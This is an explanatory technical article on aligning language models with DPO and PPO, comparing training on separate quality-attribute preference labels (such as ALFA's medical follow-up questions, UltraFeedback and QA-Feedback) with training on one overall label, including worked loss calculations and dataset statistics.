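# Aligning a language model to separate quality attributes with DPO and PPO, compared with training on one overall label

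## Preference pairs, reward models, DPO and PPO

A large language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large amount of text. This makes it good at continuing documents but not yet much use as an assistant, so developers train it further. In one later stage, preference tuning, the model learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also describes instruction tuning, which teaches the model the question-and-answer format from examples, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning, which trains it on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert says preference tuning is mostly about style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

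Most comparisons carry one coarse label, which records which response is better but not why. The alternative is to ask which response is better on one attribute at a time, such as clarity or accuracy, and keep a separate set of pairs for each. Li, Mun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, using a method they call ALFA ("alignment via fine-grained attributes"). They trained small models to ask patients better follow-up questions and compared the result with training on one overall label. Whether the extra labelling is worthwhile depends on how the training algorithms use the labels.

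### From a pair to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, the preferred one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). The responses and the preferences between them can come from people or from other language models, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a third source, votes on public forum posts. Pairs are popular partly because judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes.

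A verdict on its own is not something a model can climb towards. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rate sports teams from their match results. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often a judge will pick one over the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

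The left side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.50. A lead of one point gives 0.73, two points 0.88 and three points 0.95, so the formula allows for judges who sometimes pick the weaker response. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

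The formula also assumes that each response has a single score, which combines accuracy, clarity and all other qualities before the responses are compared. It therefore cannot represent one response being more accurate but less clear than another.

A reward model estimates that number. It is a language model in which a small output layer producing one score takes the place of the layer that predicts tokens. Training minimises

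$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over them. The expression inside the brackets is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the judge's actual verdict. The loss on a pair is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order therefore change the weights most during training. Lambert notes that most practitioners stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

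### Training on the score: PPO

With a reward model in hand, the aim is a language model whose responses score well. In reinforcement learning terms the language model is a policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses with weights $\theta$. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

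The first term is the average reward over responses that the policy writes. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures the drift. Each response has a log-ratio, the logarithm of how many times more likely the response is under the policy than under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses the policy writes, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. At $\beta = 0.05$, a response with a log-ratio of 10 loses half a point of reward.

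Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves far enough from that data will produce poor responses that score highly. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Practitioners cannot compute this objective exactly because the sets of possible prompts and responses are far too large to average over (*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026). They instead estimate it from samples, using one of several algorithms. The relevant one here is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which runs in a loop.

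The policy first *generates* a response to each prompt in a batch. The reward model then *scores* each finished response with a single number, so the prompts need no labels. In the version that Ivison and colleagues describe, the last token of the response receives this score, and each token receives its own KL penalty.

What remains is to *update* the policy. A further network, the value model, looks at each partial response and predicts the reward still to come. The difference between what came and what the value model predicted is the advantage $A_t$ of token $t$. A positive advantage means that things went better than expected from that point on, so the update makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. PPO limits how far a single batch can push:

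$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the token's current probability with its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the policy that generated the batch, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.10 when it was generated. Updates raise its probability until it passes 0.12, where the objective becomes flat and stops raising it further. If the advantage is negative, the objective becomes flat once the probability falls below 0.08. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), maximising the objective without such a limit would lead to an excessively large update. After the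 updates, the policy generates a new batch and the process repeats.

PPO uses the old policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ and the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for different purposes. The old policy is updated with every batch, and clipping against it keeps each training step small. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model over all the steps, since the reference model stays fixed.

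PPO is computationally demanding. It needs a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value model, and Ivison and colleagues found that generating responses alone took more than 95% of their training time.

### Training on the pairs: DPO

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does away with the reward model and the loop. Rafailov and colleagues began from the fact that the objective above, although nobody can compute it, has a known solution on paper:

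$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. But the equation also works backwards, giving the reward in terms of the policy:

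$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two scores for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is identical for both responses and drops out of the subtraction. Putting what is left into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

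The fraction compares the policy with the reference model on one response. Its logarithm is that response's log-ratio, written $h_w$ for the preferred response and $h_l$ for the rejected one. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin, which is how much more the policy has raised the preferred response than the rejected one, scaled by $\beta$. The loss has the same form as the reward model's, with the margin in place of the score gap.

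Take one pair partway through training, with $\beta = 2$, the value in ALFA's DPO runs. Say the preferred response has a log-ratio of +0.3, meaning the policy now makes it about 1.35 times as likely as the reference model does. The rejected response stands at −0.2, or about 0.82 times as likely. Then:

- margin: $2 \times 0.3 - 2 \times (-0.2) = 1.0$
- modelled probability that the judge prefers $y_w$: $\sigma(1.0) = 0.73$
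- loss on this pair: $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$

At the start of training the policy and the reference model were identical, so the margin was 0, the probability 0.50 and the loss 0.69. The gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which has since fallen from 0.50 to 0.27 for this pair. A pair in the wrong order by the same amount would have a weight of 0.73, so DPO gives more weight to pairs the policy still orders wrongly.

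If $\beta$ drops to 0.1 and the log-ratios stay the same, the margin shrinks to 0.05, the probability falls to 0.51, and the loss rises back to 0.67. The policy then has to move much further from the reference model to lower the loss again. A small $\beta$ therefore allows larger departures from the reference model, as it does in PPO.

A weakness of this loss is that it can fall even when the policy makes both responses less likely. Log-ratios of −0.2 and −0.7, for example, also give a margin of 1.0 and a loss of 0.31. Lambert reports that this happens in practice, with the probability of the rejected response falling further than that of the preferred one. The lost probability must move to other responses, possibly ones that appear in no pair. He adds that the practical effect is not well understood.

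Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an extreme example of this with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero, and the data contain one pair, in which the first response beats the second. A policy that gives the first response 0.1, the second zero and the third 0.9 minimises the DPO loss. The KL-penalised objective rules that policy out, because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so the third response must stay at zero. Real language models give every response some probability, so the example is a limiting case, but it illustrates that DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, whereas PPO keeps sampling from the current policy and applies the reward and the penalty to those samples. Which method produces better models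 has to be tested by experiment.

DPO and PPO use the label in nearly the same way. DPO raises or lowers the log-probability of a whole response, and PPO assigns a whole response one number as its reward. Neither method receives information about which part or quality of the response determined the label.

### What one overall label leaves out

Suppose a patient writes, "I've had a bad headache for three days and painkillers aren't helping," and a preference pair contains two possible follow-up questions.

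- **A:** "It's probably just stress, but did the pain come on within seconds or build up over hours?"
- **B:** "How have you been feeling in general lately?"

A careful judge scores both from 1 to 5 on four attributes.

| Attribute | A | B | Label for this attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the diagnosis | 5 | 2 | A better |
| Focus on one thing | 4 | 1 | A better |
| Clarity | 4 | 4 | tie, no pair |
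| Neutral wording | 1 | 5 | B better |
| Total | 14 | 12 | *coarse label:* A better |

Question A asks about something important, since a headache that peaks within seconds can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. But it also leads the patient towards a harmless explanation before they have answered. The coarse label records only that A is better, so training on it makes all of question A more likely, including "It's probably just stress". The label would have been the same if A had won on all four attributes, or by one point instead of two.

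The overall label also doesn't show how a judge weighted the attributes. If neutral wording counts double, the totals become 15 and 17, and B wins. Two judges who agree on every score in the table can therefore give opposite labels if they weight the attributes differently, and this disagreement looks like noise in the reward model's training data.

Separate labels keep more of the information in the table. The pair goes into the relevance and focus sets with A preferred, and into the neutrality set with B preferred. This is a preference conflict, meaning that one response is preferred on one attribute while the other is preferred on another attribute or overall. Li and colleagues built ALFA on the view that a single reward "conflates attributes and obscures their individual contributions".

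That is true of a single pair, but less obviously true over thousands of pairs. If leading questions lose often enough elsewhere in the data, a reward model can learn from coarse labels alone that leading wording is bad. This is harder when attributes are correlated. For example, if the judges' favourite questions are nearly always both relevant and a little leading, the labels can't separate the effects of the two attributes.

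Separate labels also lose information, because they don't record how the judge weighed the attributes against each other. The judge who wrote "A better" decided that relevance outweighed neutral wording for this patient. Whoever combines the attributes later has to make that decision again, usually with one set of weights for every prompt.

### The task and measures in ALFA

ALFA's models only write the next question to ask a patient, given what the patient has said so far. Li and colleagues started from two instruction-tuned models that Meta released in 2024, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. To make the training pairs, a larger model rewrote real questions from a medical forum to be better or worse on six attributes.

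To test whether better questions lead to better answers, they used a simulator from *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), in which an expert system can question a patient system. The patient system answers from a full patient record. The expert system has to answer a multiple-choice medical question but starts with only a little information, which in the original version was the patient's age, gender and main complaint. At each turn, it estimates whether it has enough information. If it does, it answers the medical question. If not, it asks the patient system something and adds the reply to its notes. In *MediQ*, when standard models were prompted to ask questions, their accuracy was 11.3% lower than when they answered straight away from the same initial information.

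To test ALFA, Li and colleagues replaced only the expert system's question-writing module, so the trained model never makes a diagnosis itself. An unmodified Llama 3.1 8B always decided when to stop asking and which answer to give, over at most 15 turns, and the patient system stayed the same. Any consistent difference in accuracy between two question-writing models should therefore come from their questions.

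The first of the study's two main measures is the win-rate, the share of comparisons in which OpenAI's GPT-4o picks the trained model's question over one from the untrained model of the same size. The order of the questions varies so that position does not sway the result. A model no better than its starting point scores 50%. Medical workers also ranked a smaller sample of questions.

The second is diagnostic accuracy, the share of 302 multiple-choice health questions that the expert system gets right after the trained model has questioned the patient. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and one question is worth a third of a percentage point. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the questions from forum threads, using a responder's conclusion as the correct option. Some aren't strictly about diagnosis. For example, one forum post in the study's data asks whether a prescribed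 course of vitamin D injections is too much. Medical annotators checked 298 of the questions, and their majority vote matched o1's answer for 88.6% of them and disagreed with it for roughly one in nine.

The two measures can give different results because the judge considers only the question, while accuracy depends on what the patient system can answer. The patient system's record contains only what the real patient wrote in the thread, much of it in response to other forum users' questions. An excellent question about something nobody in the thread raised can win its comparison and still get no useful answer.

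## Choosing the attributes and building a dataset for each

Separate labels are worth collecting only if the attributes are distinct. A judge must be able to assess each attribute without first deciding which response is better overall. The attribute must also matter to the goal, since training will push the model towards it whether or not anyone benefits. Finally, it must be able to vary while the rest of the response stays fixed, because otherwise the preference pairs for that attribute will teach the model several things at once.

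The usual argument for using separate attributes is that they are easier to judge than overall quality. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single* that overall verdicts are unreliable because "better" is hard to define precisely and one response rarely beats another in every respect. A narrower question, such as which of two responses is more factually accurate, is easier to answer consistently. Li and colleagues build the same idea into ALFA, which gives each attribute its own reward and requires that reward to be easier to measure than the overall one. Whether a particular set of attributes is easier to judge depends on how developers choose the attributes and collect the labels.

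### The six attributes in ALFA

Li and colleagues took their attributes from published research. The first three in the table apply to any kind of question, and the rest are specific to medicine.

| Attribute | What a good question does |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Avoids ambiguity and needless complexity |
| Focus | Aims at one specific gap in the information |
| Answerability | Suits what the person answering can be expected to know |
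| Medical accuracy | Agrees with established medical knowledge and guidelines |
| Diagnostic relevance | Asks about symptoms, risk factors or circumstances that help to tell possible diagnoses apart |
| Avoiding diagnostic bias | Doesn't lead the patient or the reasoning towards one diagnosis |

As an example of focus, they prefer "Do you have a family history of breast cancer?" to "Has anyone in your family been sick?"

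Li and colleagues based clarity on research into how doctors and patients talk to each other, focus largely on studies of how children learn by asking questions, and answerability on philosophy of language and work on how people judge what others know. For the medical attributes, they drew on the literature about clinical communication. These sources are good evidence that each attribute matters, but weaker evidence that the attributes are separate. The definitions of clarity and answerability, for instance, overlap. Li and colleagues give avoiding jargon as an example of answerability, but the definition of clarity in their rewriting prompt also rules out jargon.

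Another way to choose attributes is to start from readers' comments. In a pilot for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), three annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in 100 model responses and explained why. The researchers sorted the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. Such a list is less likely to miss something readers care about, but its reasons may overlap. When four new annotators chose from the list, they ticked an average of 3.8 reasons for each passage.

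### Rewriting real questions

ALFA's questions come from r/AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit. Some of its users are medical professionals whose credentials the moderators have checked. Li and colleagues kept threads in which a reply contained a follow-up question, then used GPT-4o to split the replies into individual questions. This gave 24,263 questions from 17,425 threads. The threads, the preference pairs and the 302 test questions make up the MediQ-AskDocs dataset.

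A thread rarely contains two alternative questions asked at the same point, so Li and colleagues created alternatives to form preference pairs. They sampled 4,463 original questions for training, 433 for validation and 620 for testing, with no post shared between the sets. They wanted the originals to vary in quality so they could make both better and worse versions. They had no direct measure of quality, so they sampled evenly from eight groups defined by whether the writer was a verified professional, whether the thread reached a conclusion and whether the patient reacted positively.

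The rewriting model was Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. For each rewrite, it received the patient's post, the original question and a definition of one attribute, with a description of five levels from worst to best. Its instruction was to make the question better or worse on that attribute and keep everything else constant. Suppose a doctor on the forum had asked about a patient's headaches. A set of rewrites for clarity might look like this:

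- *improved:* "When you have the headache, does bright light hurt your eyes?"
- *original:* "Any photophobia with the headaches?"
- *worsened:* "Is there anything with light or similar when it happens?"

Each set of three versions gives three preference pairs: improved over original, original over worsened, and improved over worsened. GPT-4o ranked the versions on the relevant attribute, using the known conclusion of the patient's case as a reference. Li and colleagues chose a judge from a different developer because models tend to favour their own writing. They kept a pair only if the judge's order matched the intended one.

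Each attribute began with 13,389 pairs (4,463 questions × 3 pairs), for a total of 80,334 across the six attributes. Of these, 69,141 (86%) remained after filtering. The table gives the share of each kind of pair that the judge confirmed.

| Attribute | Improved over worsened | Improved over original | Original over worsened | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding diagnostic bias | 99.8% | 86.9% | 94.5% | 12,548 |
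| Medical accuracy | 99.3% | 98.3% | 70.9% | 11,994 |
| Answerability | 99.6% | 98.3% | 69.4% | 11,933 |
| Diagnostic relevance | 99.2% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 11,756 |
| Focus | 92.0% | 72.8% | 75.3% | 10,660 |
| Clarity | 85.8% | 73.4% | 70.3% | 10,250 |

The judge confirmed most pairs of an improved and a worsened version, which differ the most. Clarity lost the largest share, nearly a quarter of its pairs. For medical accuracy and answerability, the judge almost always ranked the improved version above the original, but about 30% of the time it also ranked the deliberately worsened version above the original. Perhaps a large model's fluent rewrite looks better than a hasty forum comment even when the rewrite is meant to be worse.

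The filter also lets some bad pairs through. The judge had to rank the versions without ties, so if two were equally clear, its ranking would match the intended order by chance about half the time. About 30% of the original-over-worsened clarity pairs failed the filter. If all of those failures came from pairs that were equally clear, a similar number of the 70% that passed would have matched only by chance. If some of the failures were real reversals, that number would be smaller.

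Filtering seems to help a little. Li and colleagues trained models with and without the 13.9% of pairs that failed the check. With filtering, diagnostic accuracy rose from 85.4% to 87.8% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 86.1% to 88.1% for the 8-billion one, and win-rates rose by 0.8 and 1.8 points. The accuracy gains are seven and six questions out of 302. An accuracy near 87% on a test of that size has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so gains this small could be due to chance, although both measures improved for both models.

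In a comparison of rewriting directions, training on any one of the three kinds of pair improved the model, and training on all three worked best, especially for the smaller model. However, the combined set is about three times as large, so the added benefit may come from the number of pairs rather than their variety. Size also matters when comparing ALFA with coarse labels, because the coarse dataset, made by the same method, has only 12,939 pairs.

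The main weakness of rewriting is that changing one attribute often changes others. In the headache example, replacing "photophobia" with plain words makes the question clearer but also easier for the patient to answer. The pair goes into the clarity set, so a model trained on that set also learns some answerability. The filter doesn't catch this because the judge confirms only that the intended attribute changed, not that the other five stayed the same. If both changes are improvements, the final model may be no worse, but it becomes harder to tell which attribute was responsible for any improvement.

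*RATE* (2024), a method for measuring which attributes a reward model responds to, includes a way to detect such side effects. A language model rewrites a text to change one attribute, then rewrites it again to change the attribute back. The rewards did not return to their original distribution, which means that the rewriting had also altered something else, such as grammar or tone. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses similar rewrites to train reward models and treats them as approximations, since no method can produce exactly the response that would have existed with only one attribute different. A simple check for ALFA would be to have the judge compare each pair on all six attributes and count how often attributes other than the intended one changed. Li and colleagues recommend that people verify the rewrites in future work.

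Smaller edits reduce the problem. CH-Wang and colleagues had a model revise one disliked passage at a time, and they discarded sequences that failed a check on how much the text had changed. From 277 responses, they obtained 1,303 pairs of a text and its next revision. But pairs can also be too similar, and they report that DPO training on these pairs sometimes made the model collapse.

### Scoring responses on several scales

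A second method leaves the responses as they are and scores each one on every attribute. The best-known example comes from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, who collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from small open models to GPT-4, and had each write a response. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on four attributes:

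- instruction-following
- truthfulness, or agreement with the facts and the prompt
- honesty, or expressing uncertainty where the model doesn't know
- helpfulness

To make the scores consistent, Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4 a written description of what each score meant, included all four responses to a prompt together, and had it give a reason with every score.

Comparing the scores gives up to six preference pairs per prompt for each attribute, leaving out ties. Because every response is scored on every attribute, it is possible to see where preferences conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples, at least one attribute label conflicted with the overall label. In ALFA, each pair is labeled for only one attribute, so it is unknown which response would be preferred on the others.

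Two responses from different models usually differ in many ways, including length and style. Cui and colleagues tried to weaken the link between style and quality by including models of different sizes from the same family, which tend to write in a similar style but differ in quality. This doesn't remove the link entirely. Zhang and colleagues warn that reward models trained on single attributes can still favour longer responses regardless of quality. Without their correction for length, the models they trained wrote longer answers.

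The scales may also measure nearly the same thing. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a dataset in which annotators scored responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The correlations with helpfulness were:

| Attribute | HelpSteer (earlier dataset) | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943. As a rough guide, if the differences in scores between responses followed a normal distribution with that correlation, the two attributes would favour different responses in about one pair in nine. Separate datasets for them would therefore mostly contain the same pairs with the same labels. Correlations between attributes also depend on the responses. Coherence became a weaker guide to helpfulness in the newer dataset because stronger models had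 written the responses, and nearly all of them were coherent. An attribute that works well with one set of responses can thus be redundant or uninformative with another.

Scores may be correlated because correct answers really are more helpful, or because the judge's general impression of an answer affects every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes this effect in language models that judge several criteria together. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews evidence that such judges confuse qualities like fluency and relevance, and apply their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. A common precaution is to assess one criterion at a time, as in the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026).

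It is less clear that models show more halo than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, measured the halo that remained after allowing for the essays' overall quality. In the planned analysis, the average model judge showed more halo than the pooled human raters. When the researchers calibrated models and people together, the result reversed, and no model showed more halo than the more affected of two human raters. They conclude that measurements of halo depend heavily on the method, and note that correlated raw scores don't prove halo, since good essays tend to be good in several ways.

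Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's preferences with those of human annotators on 400 response pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 59.7% of the time, while guessing between a win, a tie and a loss would give 33%. The annotators agreed with one another between 55% and 58% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 is about as reliable as another human annotator. But the comparison covers only overall preferences, so it doesn't show that the honesty and truthfulness scores measure those attributes.

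Attribute names can be confusing. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reuses the UltraFeedback prompts, but the sample instructions in its appendix reverse Cui and colleagues' definitions of truthfulness and honesty. The instruction under "truthfulness" is to express uncertainty, and the one under "honesty" is to stick to the facts.

The original data also had an error in its overall scores. GPT-4 gave each response a separate overall score and a written critique. Argilla, which makes software for inspecting and labeling data, found hundreds of responses with the highest overall score, 10, but a very negative critique. Any study that uses the uncorrected overall scores as its coarse label therefore puts that label at a disadvantage.

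### Marking errors by hand

People can also label attributes by marking what is wrong with a response. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used this method to build QA-Feedback, a set of ambiguous factual questions with Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. They fine-tuned a small model, T5-large, on 1,000 written answers and had it answer the remaining 2,853 training questions and 500 development questions. Fifteen workers who had passed a qualifying test then looked for three types of error in each answer:

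- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, recorded for each part of a sentence
- facts that the passages contradict or don't support, recorded for each sentence
- missing information, recorded for the whole answer

To keep the error types separate, workers gave each passage only one label, and relevance took priority. If a statement was irrelevant, they marked it as irrelevant without checking whether it was true. Sentences with only a relevance error therefore couldn't serve as examples of correct facts, so Wu and colleagues left them out when training the factuality reward model.

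The same workers also compared four answers to each question, two at a time, and gave six overall preferences. This took about six minutes per question, the same as marking the errors in one answer. Writing a full answer took roughly 15 minutes. In a study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators needed 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses, and 455 seconds, or 9% more, to choose and also mark what they liked and disliked. Careful reading probably takes most of the time in both cases.

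Two workers each marked the same 300 QA-Feedback answers. For 83% of sentence parts, they agreed on whether there was a relevance error. They agreed on factual errors for 92% of sentences and on missing information for 85% of answers. These figures aren't corrected for chance agreement. About 75% of all answers had something missing, so two workers who guessed at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. The observed 85% is about 60% of the way from there to perfect agreement. Wu and colleagues say that agreement was higher for each error type than for overall preferences because the definitions were more concrete.

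How much annotators agree depends on what they have to do. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, agreement on the overall preference was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the exact passages and the reasons for marking them was negligible. Those annotators could mark whatever stood out to them, whereas Wu and colleagues' workers had to find every error of three defined types. Low agreement on passages doesn't necessarily make the labels wrong, because two people can mark different passages in the same response and still accept each other's criticisms. But a dataset of such labels reflects what individual annotators happened to notice.

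For relevance and factuality, Wu and colleagues didn't need to turn the marked errors into preference pairs, because they trained reward models to classify each segment as containing an error or not. For completeness, they did make pairs. Workers had corrected each answer, and the researchers identified the passage sentences that the corrected version drew on. They then sampled four new answers from the model and ranked them by how well they matched those sentences. This gave 6,821 pairs, compared with 14,981 pairs of overall preferences after dropping ties.

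The reward model for completeness picked the better answer in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model and the 50% expected from guessing. Wu and colleagues take this as support for the idea that overall quality is more ambiguous than a single attribute. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the completeness labels came from a fixed rule about overlapping text, and a model can learn a consistent rule more easily than the judgements of 15 people. Part of the 13.7-point gap may therefore come from how the researchers made the labels rather than from how clear the attribute is.

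### Attributes missing from the list

None of these methods produces labels for an attribute that nobody chose. UltraFeedback has no scale for safety, and Cui and colleagues deliberately left out conversations about it. *Helpful or Safe?* reports a test on 500 pairs from a popular version of the dataset that reduces the four scores to a single preference between two responses. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A model that scored only safety agreed in 45.2%, slightly less than chance. The labels therefore offer no reliable guidance on safety, but this isn't evidence that they teach dangerous behaviour, because many of the prompts may have little to do with safety.

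Personalisation is another example. In *PersonaFeedback* (2025), people chose the response that better suited a particular user. Their choices correlated little with any of the five HelpSteer2 attributes, so even accurate scores on all five would not have predicted which response suited the user better.

A missing attribute can do more harm with separate labels than with one overall label. Someone who gives an overall verdict can consider qualities that nobody thought to list. *Curse of Knowledge* warns that judges with a list of criteria are more likely to overlook qualities that aren't on it. In ALFA, for example, a question could be clear, relevant and unbiased but unkind, and none of the attributes would penalize the unkindness.

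One safeguard is to collect overall preferences with written reasons and check whether the list of attributes covers those reasons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a keyword count in which words related to correctness appeared in 49.4% of the reasons, coherence in 49.5% and length or detail in 31.2%. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a language model searched annotators' reasons for 24 other factors. Factors closely related to the existing attributes appeared in 90.1% of the reasons, style in 5.9% and agreement with the user's views in 1.4%. However, the annotators had been told to concentrate on substance, and people don't always know or admit what swayed them.

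Li and colleagues didn't do this for ALFA. In their tests, removing any one of the six attributes lowered diagnostic accuracy, which suggests that each is useful, but such tests can't identify a useful attribute that was never included.

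## Training with DPO on pooled attribute pairs, and handling conflicts

The simplest way to train one model on several attribute-specific datasets is data mixing, which means putting all the pairs in one training set and running ordinary DPO. Suppose there are $K$ attributes, the dataset $\mathcal{D}_k$ for attribute $k$ has $N_k$ pairs, and there are $N$ pairs altogether. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pool}}(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{N_k}{N}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_k)$$

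Each attribute's weight is its share of the pairs, $N_k/N$. A developer who wants a different balance can replace these shares with any weights that add up to one, or draw pairs from the datasets in those proportions. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, write the same loss for two attributes, helpfulness and safety, with one number setting the balance.

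ALFA's pool contains all 69,141 filtered pairs, and its DPO runs use the $\beta$ of 2 from the earlier example. The largest set, avoiding diagnostic bias, makes up 18.1% of the pool, and the smallest, clarity, makes up 14.8%. An equal split would give each attribute 16.7%, so the pool is fairly balanced, and the differences are a by-product of filtering.

These shares determine each attribute's influence only at the start of training. DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, so an attribute the policy learns quickly soon contributes little, and harder attributes account for more of each later update. Mislabelled pairs also keep a high weight, because their labels are hard for the policy to fit.

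Once pooled, the pairs no longer show which attribute each came from. Li and colleagues describe the pool as a larger set of "better vs. worse" question pairs, and DPO treats a clarity pair exactly as it would treat a pair with a coarse label. Any difference between pooled and coarse training must therefore come from which pairs the dataset contains and which question in each pair is labeled better.

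Before filtering, each original forum question in ALFA's pool appears in twelve pairs, preferred in six and rejected in six. Improved versions are always preferred and worsened versions always rejected, so training moves the policy from the worsened questions towards the improved ones, with the originals in between. This training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's diagnostic accuracy from 72.5% to 88.7%.

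### What pooling does to a conflicted pair

Suppose several attributes supply labels for the same two responses, A and B, and the labels disagree. Let $p$ be the share that favours A, and let $m$ be the margin of A over B. The average loss on this pair is

$$\ell(m) = -\,p\,\log\sigma(m)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(m) - p$. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, at $\sigma(m) = p$, which gives

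$$m^* = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Since the margin is scaled by $\beta$, the policy reaches $m^*$ when its odds of A over B are $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$ times the reference model's.

| Labels for A and B | $p$ | Best margin | Change in the odds of A over B at $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0 | none |
| 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.69 | × 1.41 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 | × 1.73 |
| 5 to 1 | 0.83 | 1.61 | × 2.24 |
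| all for A | 1.00 | no limit | no limit |

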